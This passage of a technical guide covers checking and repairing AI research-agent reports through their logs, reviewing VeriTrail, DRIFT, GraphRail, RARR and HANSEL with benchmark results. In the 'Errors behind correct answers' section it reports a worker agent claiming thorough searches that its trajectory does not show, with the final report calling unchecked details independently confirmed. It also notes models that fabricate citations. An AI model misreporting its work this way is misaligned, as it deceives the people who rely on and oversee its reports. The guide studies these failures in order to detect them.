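3. An aggregator's summary: Buyers wait 12 weeks on average.
4. The report: Buyers wait 12 weeks on average.

Here the aggregator made the mistake and the writer copied it. Comparing the report with page B gives the same result as it would if the writer had made up the average. A developer who saw only that result might rewrite the writer's instructions, which would not correct the aggregator's mistake.

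### How errors get past the writer

In many current designs, the writer can't easily catch such a mistake. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent research, each subagent searches in its own context, and the main agent receives only its report, after an automatic check. The main agent in *SearchSwarm* (2026) can't see its subagents' steps either, so the design requires them to cite a web address for every important conclusion. The main agent can use the address to verify a conclusion, but it might not do so.

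Lead agents often repeat a subagent's errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise documents with the help of a subagent, which gave them a five-sentence summary of each document. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one, for example that a well-known AI design relies on convolution instead of attention. On average, the false claim reached the final answer 40% of the time in this task, and 95% of the time when the task was to answer questions about long documents. The subagent's summaries came without the source text, so accepting a plausible one was sometimes reasonable. But in the summarising task, the models adopted 27% of the false claims even on items they had answered correctly without help.

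Errors also become harder to detect as later agents work with them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. In their example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion, the analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from it, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chains. Software that compared figures with reference data detected 92% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 67% in the final text. GPT-4o judged plausibility without seeing the sources, and its detection rate fell from 72% to 51%.

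Singh and Pawar also found that 16% of the errors survived when software checked the text after every agent, compared with 58% when it checked only the final text. This comparison is biased towards the earlier checks, because they passed corrections to the next agent while the final check could only report errors. The fall in detection is better evidence for examining the intermediate texts. Both results come from financial figures in a simple chain of small, older models, so the rates may not apply to other reports.

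### VeriTrail's way back from the report

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) starts from the report and traces each claim back one step at a time, following only the texts that could have contributed to it. Comparing each claim with every note in the log would be harder, because a run may have thousands of notes and a claim may combine several of them.

VeriTrail treats the run as a directed graph. Each node is a piece of text, such as a source passage, a note, a summary or the final report. An arrow from one text to another means the first was part of the input when the model wrote the second. The graph has no loops, because a text can't be an input to something written before it. Source passages have no inputs. Each text also has a stage number, lowest for the sources and highest for the report.

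The software needs this graph, the claims in the report (which Claimify extracts) and a number q, which controls when it gives up. It then handles each claim separately:

1. A language model breaks the claim into its parts. These help with finding evidence, but the verdict is on the whole claim.
2. The software takes the texts that were direct inputs to the report, splits them into sentences and gives each sentence an identifier. The model returns the identifiers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also summarises them. The software discards any identifier that doesn't exist, so the evidence can't include an invented sentence.
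3. The model gives an interim verdict: "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". For this it reads the full text of any source passage that yielded evidence, but only the summary of evidence from other texts. If it selected no sentences in step 2, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
4. The software steps back. After "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", it moves to the inputs of the texts that yielded evidence. After "Not Fully Supported", it moves to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
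5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 with these inputs until it meets a stopping rule.

The software skips texts it has already checked, except for source passages where it found evidence, which remain available for later verdicts. Otherwise, a claim based partly on a page and partly on a note would lose the page's evidence as soon as the software moved to the note's inputs.

The software stops checking in three cases. If the only texts left are source passages that have already yielded evidence, the latest verdict is final. If no texts are left, the final verdict is "Not Fully Supported". The final verdict is also "Not Fully Supported" after q such verdicts in a row, even if the software hasn't reached the sources.

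For a supported claim, the selected sentences form a trail from the report back to the sources. For an unsupported claim, the software uses the interim verdicts to find where the error entered. Let n be the last round in which the claim was "Fully Supported", and V(n) the set of texts that yielded evidence in that round. Then

error stages = { stage(v) : v ∈ V(n) and v is not a source passage }

If the texts in round n established the claim but their inputs did not, the model must have added the unsupported content when it wrote those texts. If the first q verdicts are all "Not Fully Supported", the error stage is the report itself. If the claim never gets "Fully Supported" and at least one of those verdicts was "Inconclusive", the software usually can't name a stage.

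With q = 1, VeriTrail should check claim 2 against the aggregator's summary in round 1 and find that the summary fully supports it. In round 2 it should check the reader's note, which doesn't fully support the claim, so it should stop and identify the aggregator's stage as the error stage. If the writer had added "on average" itself, the claim would have failed in round 1, and the error stage would have been the report.

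The rule finds the step where the whole claim first appeared, so it can miss smaller changes made earlier. In this chain, the word "some" was already missing from the reader's note. Someone repairing the agent should therefore read the whole trail, not just the stage that VeriTrail identifies.

Microsoft's blog post on *VeriTrail* gives a real example with q = 2. An answer about the car market claimed that problems with repairing electric-vehicle batteries contribute to weak retail sales in China. The closest sentence among the answer's direct inputs said that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, but didn't mention China. One step further back, a text linked battery repair to the Chinese market but not to sales. VeriTrail found no support for the claim in either round, so it placed the error in the final answer. The model seems to have merged two statements and dropped the "may".

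### How well VeriTrail works

No existing dataset included all the intermediate texts, so Metropolitansky and Larson built two:

- The book dataset has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. A model summarised each book in chunks, then summarised the summaries until one remained. Each graph had about 71 texts. About 14% of the claims were unsupported.
- The news dataset has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 articles. The answers came from GraphRAG, a system that extracts people, places and other entities from documents, groups them and writes a report on each group before it answers questions. Each graph had about 114,000 texts. About 26% of the claims were unsupported.

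These figures make the news labels look more certain than they are. Agreement among the five annotators was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others were reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

The table compares VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, with methods that check claims directly against the sources. Each cell gives the result for books, then for news, in percent. F1 here is the average of the scores for supported and unsupported claims.

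| Method | F1 | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 44.1 / 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8 / 55.9 | 75.6 / 84.5 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4o | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8 / 57.5 | 39.6 / 66.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (entailment) | 62.2 / 72.1 | 60.4 / 43.3 | 29.9 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading all the sources | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 70.1 | 33.7 / 29.4 |
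| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading as much as fits | 60.7 / 62.9 | 17.7 / 29.1 | 68.0 / 60.7 |
| AlignScore (entailment) | 59.6 / 60.4 | 61.5 / 55.1 | 26.8 / 37.6 |
| INFUSE (entailment) | 40.5 / 20.0 | 82.3 / 100.0 | 17.0 / 24.6 |

Both versions of VeriTrail had a higher F1 than every other method, even though the embedding search and entailment models used the settings that worked best on the same data. With q = 1, VeriTrail caught nearly nine in ten unsupported claims, but about half of its flags were false. With q = 3, most of its flags were correct, but it missed 44% of the unsupported news claims.

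The value of q can also change the verdict. Suppose page A gives a figure, the reader's note leaves it out, and the writer supplies the right figure from memory. With q = 1, VeriTrail stops at the note and calls the claim unsupported. With a higher q, it can continue to page A and find the support. A log check treats everything the agent received as evidence, so it needs a q high enough to reach the pages. A low q is useful for checking whether each agent used only its own inputs.

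The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Besides GPT-4o, VeriTrail ran on DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. It beat the other methods with all of them, except on F1 with Mistral Large. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, especially when reading all the sources at once, so the gap between the methods may have changed.

Tracing a claim back through the texts explains only part of the gain in accuracy. On about a third of the data, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but had an embedding search return 15 texts instead of having a language model select sentences. For books, F1 fell from 69 to 62, below the 67 for an embedding search of the sources alone. For news, it fell from 81 to 78, still above the 72 for searching the sources alone. Selection by a language model helped in both cases, but tracing improved the verdicts only for news, so the main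 reason to trace a claim is to find where the error entered.

Tracing can also be cheap. With q = 1, checking a claim cost an average of $0.90 for books and $1.22 for news on GPT-4o, but $0.09 and $0.14 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. VeriTrail checked 38% of the texts for each book claim and 0.3% for each news claim, because it followed only the branches that might be relevant to the claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson read 60 of the wrong verdicts from each dataset. In one, the model accepted that a character was eager to reunite with "her husband" because the text described her looking forward to seeing him, although the evidence didn't show that they were married. In another, it accepted that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine when the evidence covered only its member states. It also rejected a correct claim about Nike's sales in North America because it had selected the sales figure without the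 heading that named the region.

### Where the errors entered

For the unsupported claims it correctly identified, VeriTrail traced most errors to stages before the final text. In the book dataset, it traced 32% to the final summary and the rest to earlier summaries. In the news dataset, it traced 22% to the final answer and 41% to the reports on groups of entities.

These shares are less reliable than the verdicts, because nobody labeled by hand where each error entered. Metropolitansky and Larson ran VeriTrail with different models and settings and found similar overall distributions. But every version used the same rule, so they could all have made the same mistake. The versions also located errors in an average of only 24 book claims and 32 news claims.

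Both datasets come from processes with fixed steps, in which the writing step never received the sources. A research agent may have pages and notes in its context together, so both would be direct inputs to the report. VeriTrail would then check them in the same round and might not show which one caused an error. VeriTrail should be most informative when separate agents pass summaries to each other and the log records what each of them received.

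### DRIFT's ledger of claims

VeriTrail starts from the claims in the report, so it can miss a bad decision that no claim reflects, such as abandoning a good source too early. Wang and colleagues, who built the TELBench benchmark, also developed DRIFT, which uses a language model in several passes to read the whole trajectory and look for claims the agent came to rely on.

In its first pass, the model compiles a ledger of the few claims that could change the outcome, ideally three to five. Each entry has six fields:

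c = (a, i, b, U, τ, σ)

The table explains them with claim 2, on the assumption that a planning agent in the invented run cancelled a search for waiting times because the aggregator's summary seemed to answer the question.

| Field | Meaning | Entry for claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Text of the claim | Buyers wait 12 weeks on average. |
| i | Step that introduces it | The aggregator's summary |
| b | First step where it affects later work | The cancelled search |
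| U | Later steps that use it | The cancelled search and the report |
| τ | Type: entity, constraint, evidence, retrieval, computation or process | Evidence |
| σ | Status: exploratory, tentative, consequential or finalised | Finalised |

The status keeps DRIFT from counting normal exploration as an error. An agent that searches for "average wait 12 weeks" is only testing an idea, and the claim starts to matter when the agent treats it as settled.

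In the next pass, the model looks for evidence in the trajectory and gives each claim one of four support labels. The heat-pump report has a likely example of each:

- **Direct:** the trajectory establishes the decisive point. Page A's figures do this for the 30% rise in sales.
- **Weak:** there is related evidence, but the decisive point is only implied, unchecked or based on a snippet. The claim that the subsidy caused the rise depends on the snippet for page C.
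- **Missing:** nothing in the trajectory establishes the claim. This applies to the start date of April 2022.
- **Conflicting:** the evidence contradicts the claim, as page B appears to do for the average wait.

This pass is designed to flag too much. Specialist prompts, one for each claim type in the ledger, then check the doubtful claims. They can confirm a suspected error, dismiss it, or reassign it to the step where the agent committed to the claim.

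The final pass traces which steps depended on the remaining claims. A step counts as an error if it commits to a harmful claim, reuses it, amplifies it or puts it in the final answer. For claim 2, DRIFT should mark the aggregator's summary as the first error and the cancelled search and the report as later ones. DRIFT infers this dependence from the text and doesn't rerun the agent without the claim to see what would change.

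### Testing DRIFT on real trajectories

To create the labels for TELBench, two language models first proposed errors in each of the 2,790 trajectories. Two experts from a group of seven then checked the proposals against the full trajectory and could change or add labels. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the work. The benchmark has 1,000 test cases, 600 easy and 400 hard. The hard cases are longer or have subtler errors.

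The table shows how well four models found the erroneous steps and how often they identified the earliest one. "Plain prompt" means the model read the trajectory once and listed the errors.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
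| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT did much better with every model, and the ledger produced the largest part of the gain. A more elaborate agent was not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave the same task to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, F1 ranged from 12 to 38, depending on the agent and the model. DRIFT uses about three times as much text as a plain prompt with GPT-5.4 and nearly five times as much with Gemini.

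Finding the first error is still difficult. The best result was 24%, and on the hard cases DRIFT found it between 7% and 12% of the time, so the step it identifies is best treated as a place to start reading. Newer models may do better, but in a test of several sizes of Qwen models, results did not improve steadily with size.

Every test case contains at least one error, so these results don't show how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm on a run without errors. Most of the tasks also require only short answers. A long report can contain hundreds of claims, far more than a ledger of three to five entries can cover, so a checker would probably need a separate ledger for each section.

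### Errors behind correct answers

Across the full set of trajectories, Wang and colleagues labeled at least one error in 97.3% of those that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a correct one. Checking only the final answers would have missed the errors in the trajectories that ended correctly.

In one such run, the task was to find the title of an essay on a 19th-century conflict, written by a doctoral candidate in history. One clue was that the author later gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent asked a worker (subagent) to find historians who fit this description.

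The worker reported searching thoroughly and finding that Alexis Peri matched, with seven talks. But the trajectory contained no searches or page visits by the worker, and several of the listed talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the finding anyway. It also presented other details, including Peri's education and the essay's acknowledgments, as verified, and the final report repeated that everything had been independently confirmed.

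The title was correct, and many of the plain prompts found no error in the run. When DRIFT ran on Claude or DeepSeek, it marked the worker's report, the main agent's adoption of it and the final answer. The searches may be missing only because the log is incomplete, so the worker might have done the research. Even so, nobody could verify the seven talks from the log, so the final report shouldn't have described them as confirmed.

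The annotators found errors in 2.9% of retrieval steps, 60.5% of the steps in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Someone with time to read only part of a log should start with the points where the agent decided something was settled. Zhan and colleagues use the term "propagation hallucination" for later steps that build on earlier unsupported content.

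### Using only the evidence available at the time

A page can't support a note that the agent wrote before opening it. Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, build this rule into GraphRail, a checker for agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. (It is unrelated to GraphRAG.)

GraphRail compares the reasoning at turn t only with D(<t), the documents retrieved before that turn. The prompt for step-by-step checking in *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step responsible for an error, similarly gives the judge the trajectory only up to the step it is judging.

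A small language model converts the question, the documents and each reasoning step into triples, such as "heat-pump sales in 2024 – were – 52,000". For the question, it leaves a blank where the answer belongs. Software then compares the triples part by part. It accepts a match only if even the weakest part has a similarity of at least 0.60, so a matching name can't compensate for a different relationship. Fixed rules then assign one of six states to each thing the question requires:

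- **Conflict:** the reasoning and the documents give different values.
- **Unsupported:** the reasoning gives a value that no document supports.
- **Grounded:** the documents support the reasoning.
- **Unused:** the documents have the evidence, but the reasoning ignores it.
- **Open:** the reasoning addresses the point without giving an unsupported value, and the evidence is not there yet.
- **Missing:** neither the documents nor the reasoning covers the point.

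GraphRail also checks other factual claims in the reasoning. It flags a finished trajectory if any turn has a conflicting or unsupported claim, or if something the question requires is still missing at the end.

Jeon and colleagues tested GraphRail with three agent frameworks and three sets of questions that require combining several facts. They labeled 500 trajectories by hand for each of the nine combinations of framework and question set. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to extract the triples, GraphRail caught 87% to 98.5% of the faulty trajectories, while GPT-4.1-mini as a judge caught 32% to 62%. But GraphRail's flags were less reliable, with 49% to 96% of them correct, compared with 80% to nearly 100% for GPT-4.1-mini.

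The high detection rates are less impressive because errors were so common. In the failure analysis of one framework, Search-R1, about 55% of the trajectories on the HotpotQA questions had an error. If the same labels apply to the main test, flagging every trajectory would have caught all the errors, and 55% of the flags would have been correct. GraphRail caught 96% of the errors, and 58% of its flags were correct, so it did little to separate good trajectories from bad ones. The paper's main measure, F6, weights detection so heavily that flagging everything would score about 98, compared with 94 for GraphRail.

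The failure analysis also found flawed trajectories behind about 20% of Search-R1's correct answers on HotpotQA, 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 44% on MuSiQue. The agents and questions in this analysis are much simpler than a long research run, but the result is consistent with the errors Wang and colleagues found in successful runs.

GraphRail can also give an agent feedback while it is still searching, such as an instruction to reconsider an unsupported claim. The feedback raised Search-R1's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.8% to 46.4%, but it lowered the ReAct framework's accuracy on two of the three question sets. Jeon and colleagues suggest that ReAct's format made the feedback blend in with the retrieved evidence.

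A log check should apply the time rule to each text separately. Suppose the aggregator in the heat-pump run had written "April 2022" from memory, and the agent had then opened a government page with that date before writing the report. Claim 4 in the report would be supported, even though the aggregator's summary was unsupported when it was written. The report would need only a citation to the page, but the developer would still have an aggregator that fills gaps from memory.

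## Revising the report after the check

Fixing the aggregator will help the next run, but it won't correct the report from this one. An editor, either a person or a language model, has to repair the faulty sentences without making the correct ones worse.

### Which repair suits which verdict

| Result of the check | Repair |
|---|---|
| Misattributed | Change the citation to the source that supports the claim. |
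| Supported by the log, but without a citation | Add the citation. |
| Unsupported; a passage makes a weaker version of the point | Weaken the wording to match the passage. |
| Unsupported; a passage contradicts the claim | Correct the figure or statement. |
| Unsupported; no passage mentions it | Search again. If that finds nothing, delete the claim. |
| Supported only by a snippet | Try to open the page. If that fails, tell the reader how thin the evidence is. |
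| Passages conflict, or the judge is unsure | Pass the claim to a person. |

It makes sense to look for a better citation before deleting a claim, because the agent has often read the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues searched for the evidence missing from 2,607 partly supported claims in clinical answers from 14 models, and found a passage for 94% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 87% to 98%.

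Finding a better source shouldn't change the verdict on the original citation. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that checks page references in long documents. The system bases its verdict only on the cited page and uses the two pages on either side only to suggest a correction. A log check also needs to keep verdicts and corrections separate, or the wrong citation will disappear from the error count as soon as the checker finds the right one.

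When the wording is too strong, the editor has to decide how much to change. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) has a scale for this, based on how far the claim misleads the reader:

- **None:** the missing details don't matter.
- **Append:** a condition is missing, but adding it would hardly change what the reader takes away.
- **Revise:** the claim is too broad or too certain, but would hold with an important qualification.
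- **Recast:** the evidence calls for a much narrower or a mixed conclusion.
- **Replace:** no added qualification could make the claim faithful.

The scale is a good reason not to add a caveat to everything. A caveat is the easiest edit, but it can't fix a claim whose main point is wrong.

A model asked to supply a missing citation may fabricate one. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) had models write literature reviews on six subtopics and required a citation for each, although the supplied papers covered only four. When GPT-5.2 was free to use other literature, it fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, mostly by attaching the wrong author or year to a real paper's identifier. When the rules allowed only the supplied papers and required a placeholder for any gap, it fabricated none and marked all 30 gaps. An editing model should therefore choose citations from the log's list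 of sources and have a way to report that none fits.

Deleting the flagged claims is the simplest repair, but it can remove a large part of a text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three strategies on the same 916 answers. A checker had flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers.

| Strategy | Claims that remain |
|---|---|
| Delete every flagged claim | 62.0% |
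| Substitute text from the source where possible, otherwise delete | 71.6% |
| Rewrite where possible, then try substitution, otherwise delete | 79.3% |

These figures count all remaining claims, right or wrong. Some of the deleted claims were probably sound, since checkers wrongly flag many claims. A person should at least look at a claim before an automated editor deletes it.

### RARR: search, compare, edit

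Gao and colleagues set out the basic procedure for automated revision in RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision). RARR takes a finished text from any language model, searches the web for evidence and edits the text to agree with what it finds. Earlier editing systems were trained on particular kinds of text, but RARR needs only a general model (PaLM in the original tests) and a few examples in the prompt.

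One of those examples is a passage about the nose, which claims that airflow switches between the nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR handles such a passage in five steps:

1. **Questions.** The model writes questions that cover everything in the passage, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and RARR combines the results.
2. **Retrieval.** RARR enters each question into Google Search, divides the first five pages into extracts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant extract. In the example, it gives an average of about two hours.
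3. **Agreement test.** The model works out how the passage and the extract would each answer the question, then compares the answers. If they agree, RARR leaves the passage alone.
4. **Edit.** If they disagree, the model first identifies the words to change and then rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.
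5. **Evidence list.** RARR selects up to five extracts to accompany the revised text.

The agreement test prevents unnecessary edits. In one passage, ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. An extract described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive species in general, which doesn't contradict the passage. Without the test, the model still changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

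#### Measuring a revision

Gao and colleagues score a revision on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences in the revised text y that a reader would accept on the evidence A:

Attr(y, A) = average of AIS(s, A) over all sentences s in y

AIS(s, A) is 1 if the sentence passes the "According to A, s" test and 0 if it doesn't.

An attribution score alone is easy to game. An editor could replace the whole text with a copy of any page it found, and every sentence would pass because the page supports itself. It could also delete everything that is hard to support. EFEC, one of the systems tested, roughly did the second with two sentences that named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the years of its creation and its report. EFEC cut them to one sentence with the year of creation, and scored 100% for attribution.

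The preservation score penalises such edits. It compares the revised text y with the original x:

Pres(x, y) = I(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

I is 1 if human annotators find that the revision completely preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn x into y. RARR corrected the year of the commission's report from 2016 to 2015, which changes one of 131 characters, so the second factor is about 0.99. EFEC's version scored 0 because it lost the original intent.

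The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × Attr × Pres / (Attr + Pres)

The table gives the results for 150 test passages of each type. Each cell shows attribution before and after editing, then preservation, in percent.

| System | Factual answers | Chains of reasoning | Answers in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35 → 43; 83 | 25 → 32; 85 | 13 → 28; 78 |
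| EFEC | 35 → 48; 10 | 25 → 52; 4 | 13 → 49; 24 |
| LaMDA | 18 → 30; 21 | 16 → 27; 34 | 16 → 27; 12 |

EFEC gained the most attribution, but it changed so much of the text that its F1 was only 7 to 32, compared with 42 to 57 for RARR. Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand and made them fully attributable while preserving 88% of the original, so preserving the text doesn't require gains as small as RARR's. Today's models would probably do better than PaLM.

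RARR's mistakes are still worth knowing about because some don't depend much on the model. It changed a television series's original network from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page about reruns. The edit was short enough to pass the size limit. In another passage, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

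RARR also tends to keep claims when it finds no evidence for them. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a Qwen model, which made 33 unsupported claims in 512 trials. The model corrected all 33 after receiving evidence that ruled them out, but changed none after a response that contained no information. An editing model may therefore need an explicit instruction to remove a claim when a search finds nothing.

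### Using the log as evidence

A log check has already done most of RARR's research. It has paired each claim with passages and reached a verdict, so the editor can start revising without first writing questions or searching the web.

RARR and a log check also treat missing evidence differently. RARR edits text only when evidence disagrees with it, so it would change claim 4 of the heat-pump report only if it found a page with a different date. A log check flags the claim even without such a page.

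Editing a report to match the log makes it more faithful to the research, but not necessarily more accurate. In the earlier bridge example, an editor who trusted the page would replace the right year with a wrong one. When an important claim contradicts the log, searching again is better than assuming the page is right.

A new search should start from a neutral question. Gao and colleagues give the example of a claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the sentence itself found an article that repeated it. Asking which state produces the most peaches found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

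The refinement agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* searches again for every claim that matters to the report's conclusions, then keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes it. Anything a new search finds should go into the log with its date and a label showing that it was found after the first draft.

### How revision can damage a report

The obvious way to revise a report is to send the list of errors back to the agent. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen et al.) tested how well five research agents revise their own reports. Each question came with a list of points that experts expected a good report to cover. After the first draft, a simulated user asked the agent to add a missing point, change the format, or simply reflect on the report and revise it.

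The agents carried out about nine in ten of the specific requests, but they damaged other parts of the report. When the user asked for one missing point, an average of 31% of the points already covered got worse or disappeared. The average loss was 21% for requests about format, which should not affect the content, and 13% for general reflection. A language model scored the reports, and two of the researchers agreed with at least 95% of its judgments in a sample of the losses.

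After revision, reports from OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research had on average 7 fewer supported claims and 11 fewer citations. When Perplexity's agent had to reflect on its report, 68% of the revised versions had no citations.

Better instructions solved only part of the problem. For the OpenAI agent, turning the request to add a missing point into a detailed edit plan reduced the share of damaged points from 30% to 16%. Giving the job to a separate editing model reduced it to 11%. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 22 percentage points with the plain request, 26 with the plan and 30 with the separate editor. In a trial on ten questions, the larger o3 model still damaged 19% of the points. These tests did not include repairing an unsupported claim, but an agent that rewrites its whole report to fix one sentence runs the same risk.

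Repeated edits make the damage worse. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of opposite tasks, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would restore the original document. The three best models lost 3% to 6% of the content after two edits and about 25% after twenty. Four models that also had tools for reading, writing and running code did slightly worse, partly because they tended to rewrite whole files instead of making targeted changes. These tasks are much harder than repairing a sentence, and newer models may do better, but there is little reason to let a model retype a report when software can insert one sentence.

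#### Too cautious or too bold

An editor can also change the strength of claims that needed no change. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would "hold up under peer review", GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. GPT-6 Astra retracted about as many claims when asked for scientific accuracy, but almost none when asked to polish the text.

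It is less clear how many of these retractions were mistakes. A language model labeled about a third of them as retractions of supported claims, under both the peer-review prompt and one that mentioned reviewers' likely concerns. But the model saw only a summary of each paper's evidence, and human annotators rejected so many of its other labels that Liao and colleagues draw no conclusions from them.

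Two PhD students then compared the full papers with rewrites made under the prompt about reviewers' concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and none of these retracted a claim that both considered supported. However, the rewrites weakened four such claims, and both students found all four changes unnecessary. They also judged 60 added qualifications from three models and agreed that 36 were redundant. On this evidence, rewrites add needless qualifications more often than they remove sound claims.

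Automated reviewers may encourage those caveats. When Liao and colleagues removed only the added caveats, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.8 points out of 10. Some of that drop may be due to other content lost along with the caveats. Still, an editor that keeps whichever version an AI reviewer prefers could fill a report with caveats.

Asking a model to make text more compelling pushes the wording the other way. Jha and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 suitably cautious paragraphs, along with the data behind them, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Software compared each revision with the original and counted it as drifting if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge.

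All 45 revisions drifted. The researchers then added rules forbidding any change that lacked evidence or made a claim more certain. With these rules, 28 of 45 revisions still drifted (63% for GPT-4o-mini and 60% for GPT-5.2). The models no longer added superlatives, but they still removed 40 hedges, compared with 151 without the rules. The test used only three invented paragraphs and two older models. The rules were also only in the prompt, so nothing blocked a revision that broke them.

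### A safer way to edit

These results favour a process in which the model writes as little as possible and software controls what enters the report:

1. **Edit only flagged claims.** The model receives the flagged sentence, its neighbours for context, the verdict and the relevant passages. It returns a replacement for that sentence, and software inserts it. The rest of the report stays exactly as it was.
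2. **Find the sentences that depend on it.** If a figure changes, any summary, comparison or calculation that uses it may have to change as well. This is how to avoid the mistake about Homer Simpson's fingers.
3. **Check the new sentences.** The checker splits each replacement into claims and judges them like any others. In the comparison of repair strategies, only 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites passed the final check.
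4. **Compare the old and new text.** Software lists every number, name, citation and hedge that the edit added or removed. Each addition needs a passage, and each removal needs a reason.
5. **Stop early.** If a claim fails again after one or two attempts, it goes to a person.

An editor can make almost any claim pass the recheck by weakening it. "Sales may have changed" would pass against page A but is useless to the reader. Comparing the revised claim with the original, as well as rechecking it, shows how much information the edit removed. Using a different judge for the recheck also helps, since a rewrite might pass only because the first judge misses that kind of error.

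RARR's size limit is also useful, but the editor shouldn't apply it to single sentences. Correcting claim 2 from "Buyers wait 12 weeks on average" to "Some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks" changes more than half of the original characters, so a limit on each sentence would reject the right repair. Sending large edits to a person is better than rejecting them automatically.

Sending the agent all flagged claims in one round is also better than sending them one at a time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agents damaged less of the report when a request listed several missing points.

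### Showing a person the evidence

Some claims need a person's decision, but few people will read a complete log before deciding. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found that only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages in 96 web-agent runs were useful for verifying the answer. The rest included failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

HANSEL is a program that converts a research agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with the agent's view of the page, its reasoning, its action and the web address. GPT-5.4 then selects the pages the answer is based on and the relevant parts of each. HANSEL opens these pages in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, for example, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the same page.

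Across the 96 runs, 80% of the pages HANSEL selected were relevant, and it found 86% of all relevant pages. It sometimes highlighted text that came from the agent's reasoning and wasn't on the page.

In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces listed the agent's steps. The table shows the averages.

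| Measure | HANSEL | Source links |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the participant's answer was correct | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Effort, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Correct answers overall | 82% | 75% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 68% | 61% |
| Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Participants' confidence also rose significantly, even though those using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the agent had made a mistake. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right.

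For a log check, HANSEL would need to show the person the stored text that the agent received as well as the live page, which may have changed since the run. The tasks in the study had short answers, but a report with hundreds of claims would need a way to show the evidence for each one. Starting with the flagged claims would keep this manageable.

### Revising the heat-pump report

Sentence 1, "Sales rose 30%," is supported but doesn't say which years it covers. The editor can add the years and figures from page A: "Sales rose 30%, from 40,000 in 2023 to 52,000 in 2024." Strictly, this breaks the rule about editing only flagged claims, but the judge had recorded the missing years as a reservation, and a reader could misunderstand the figure without them.

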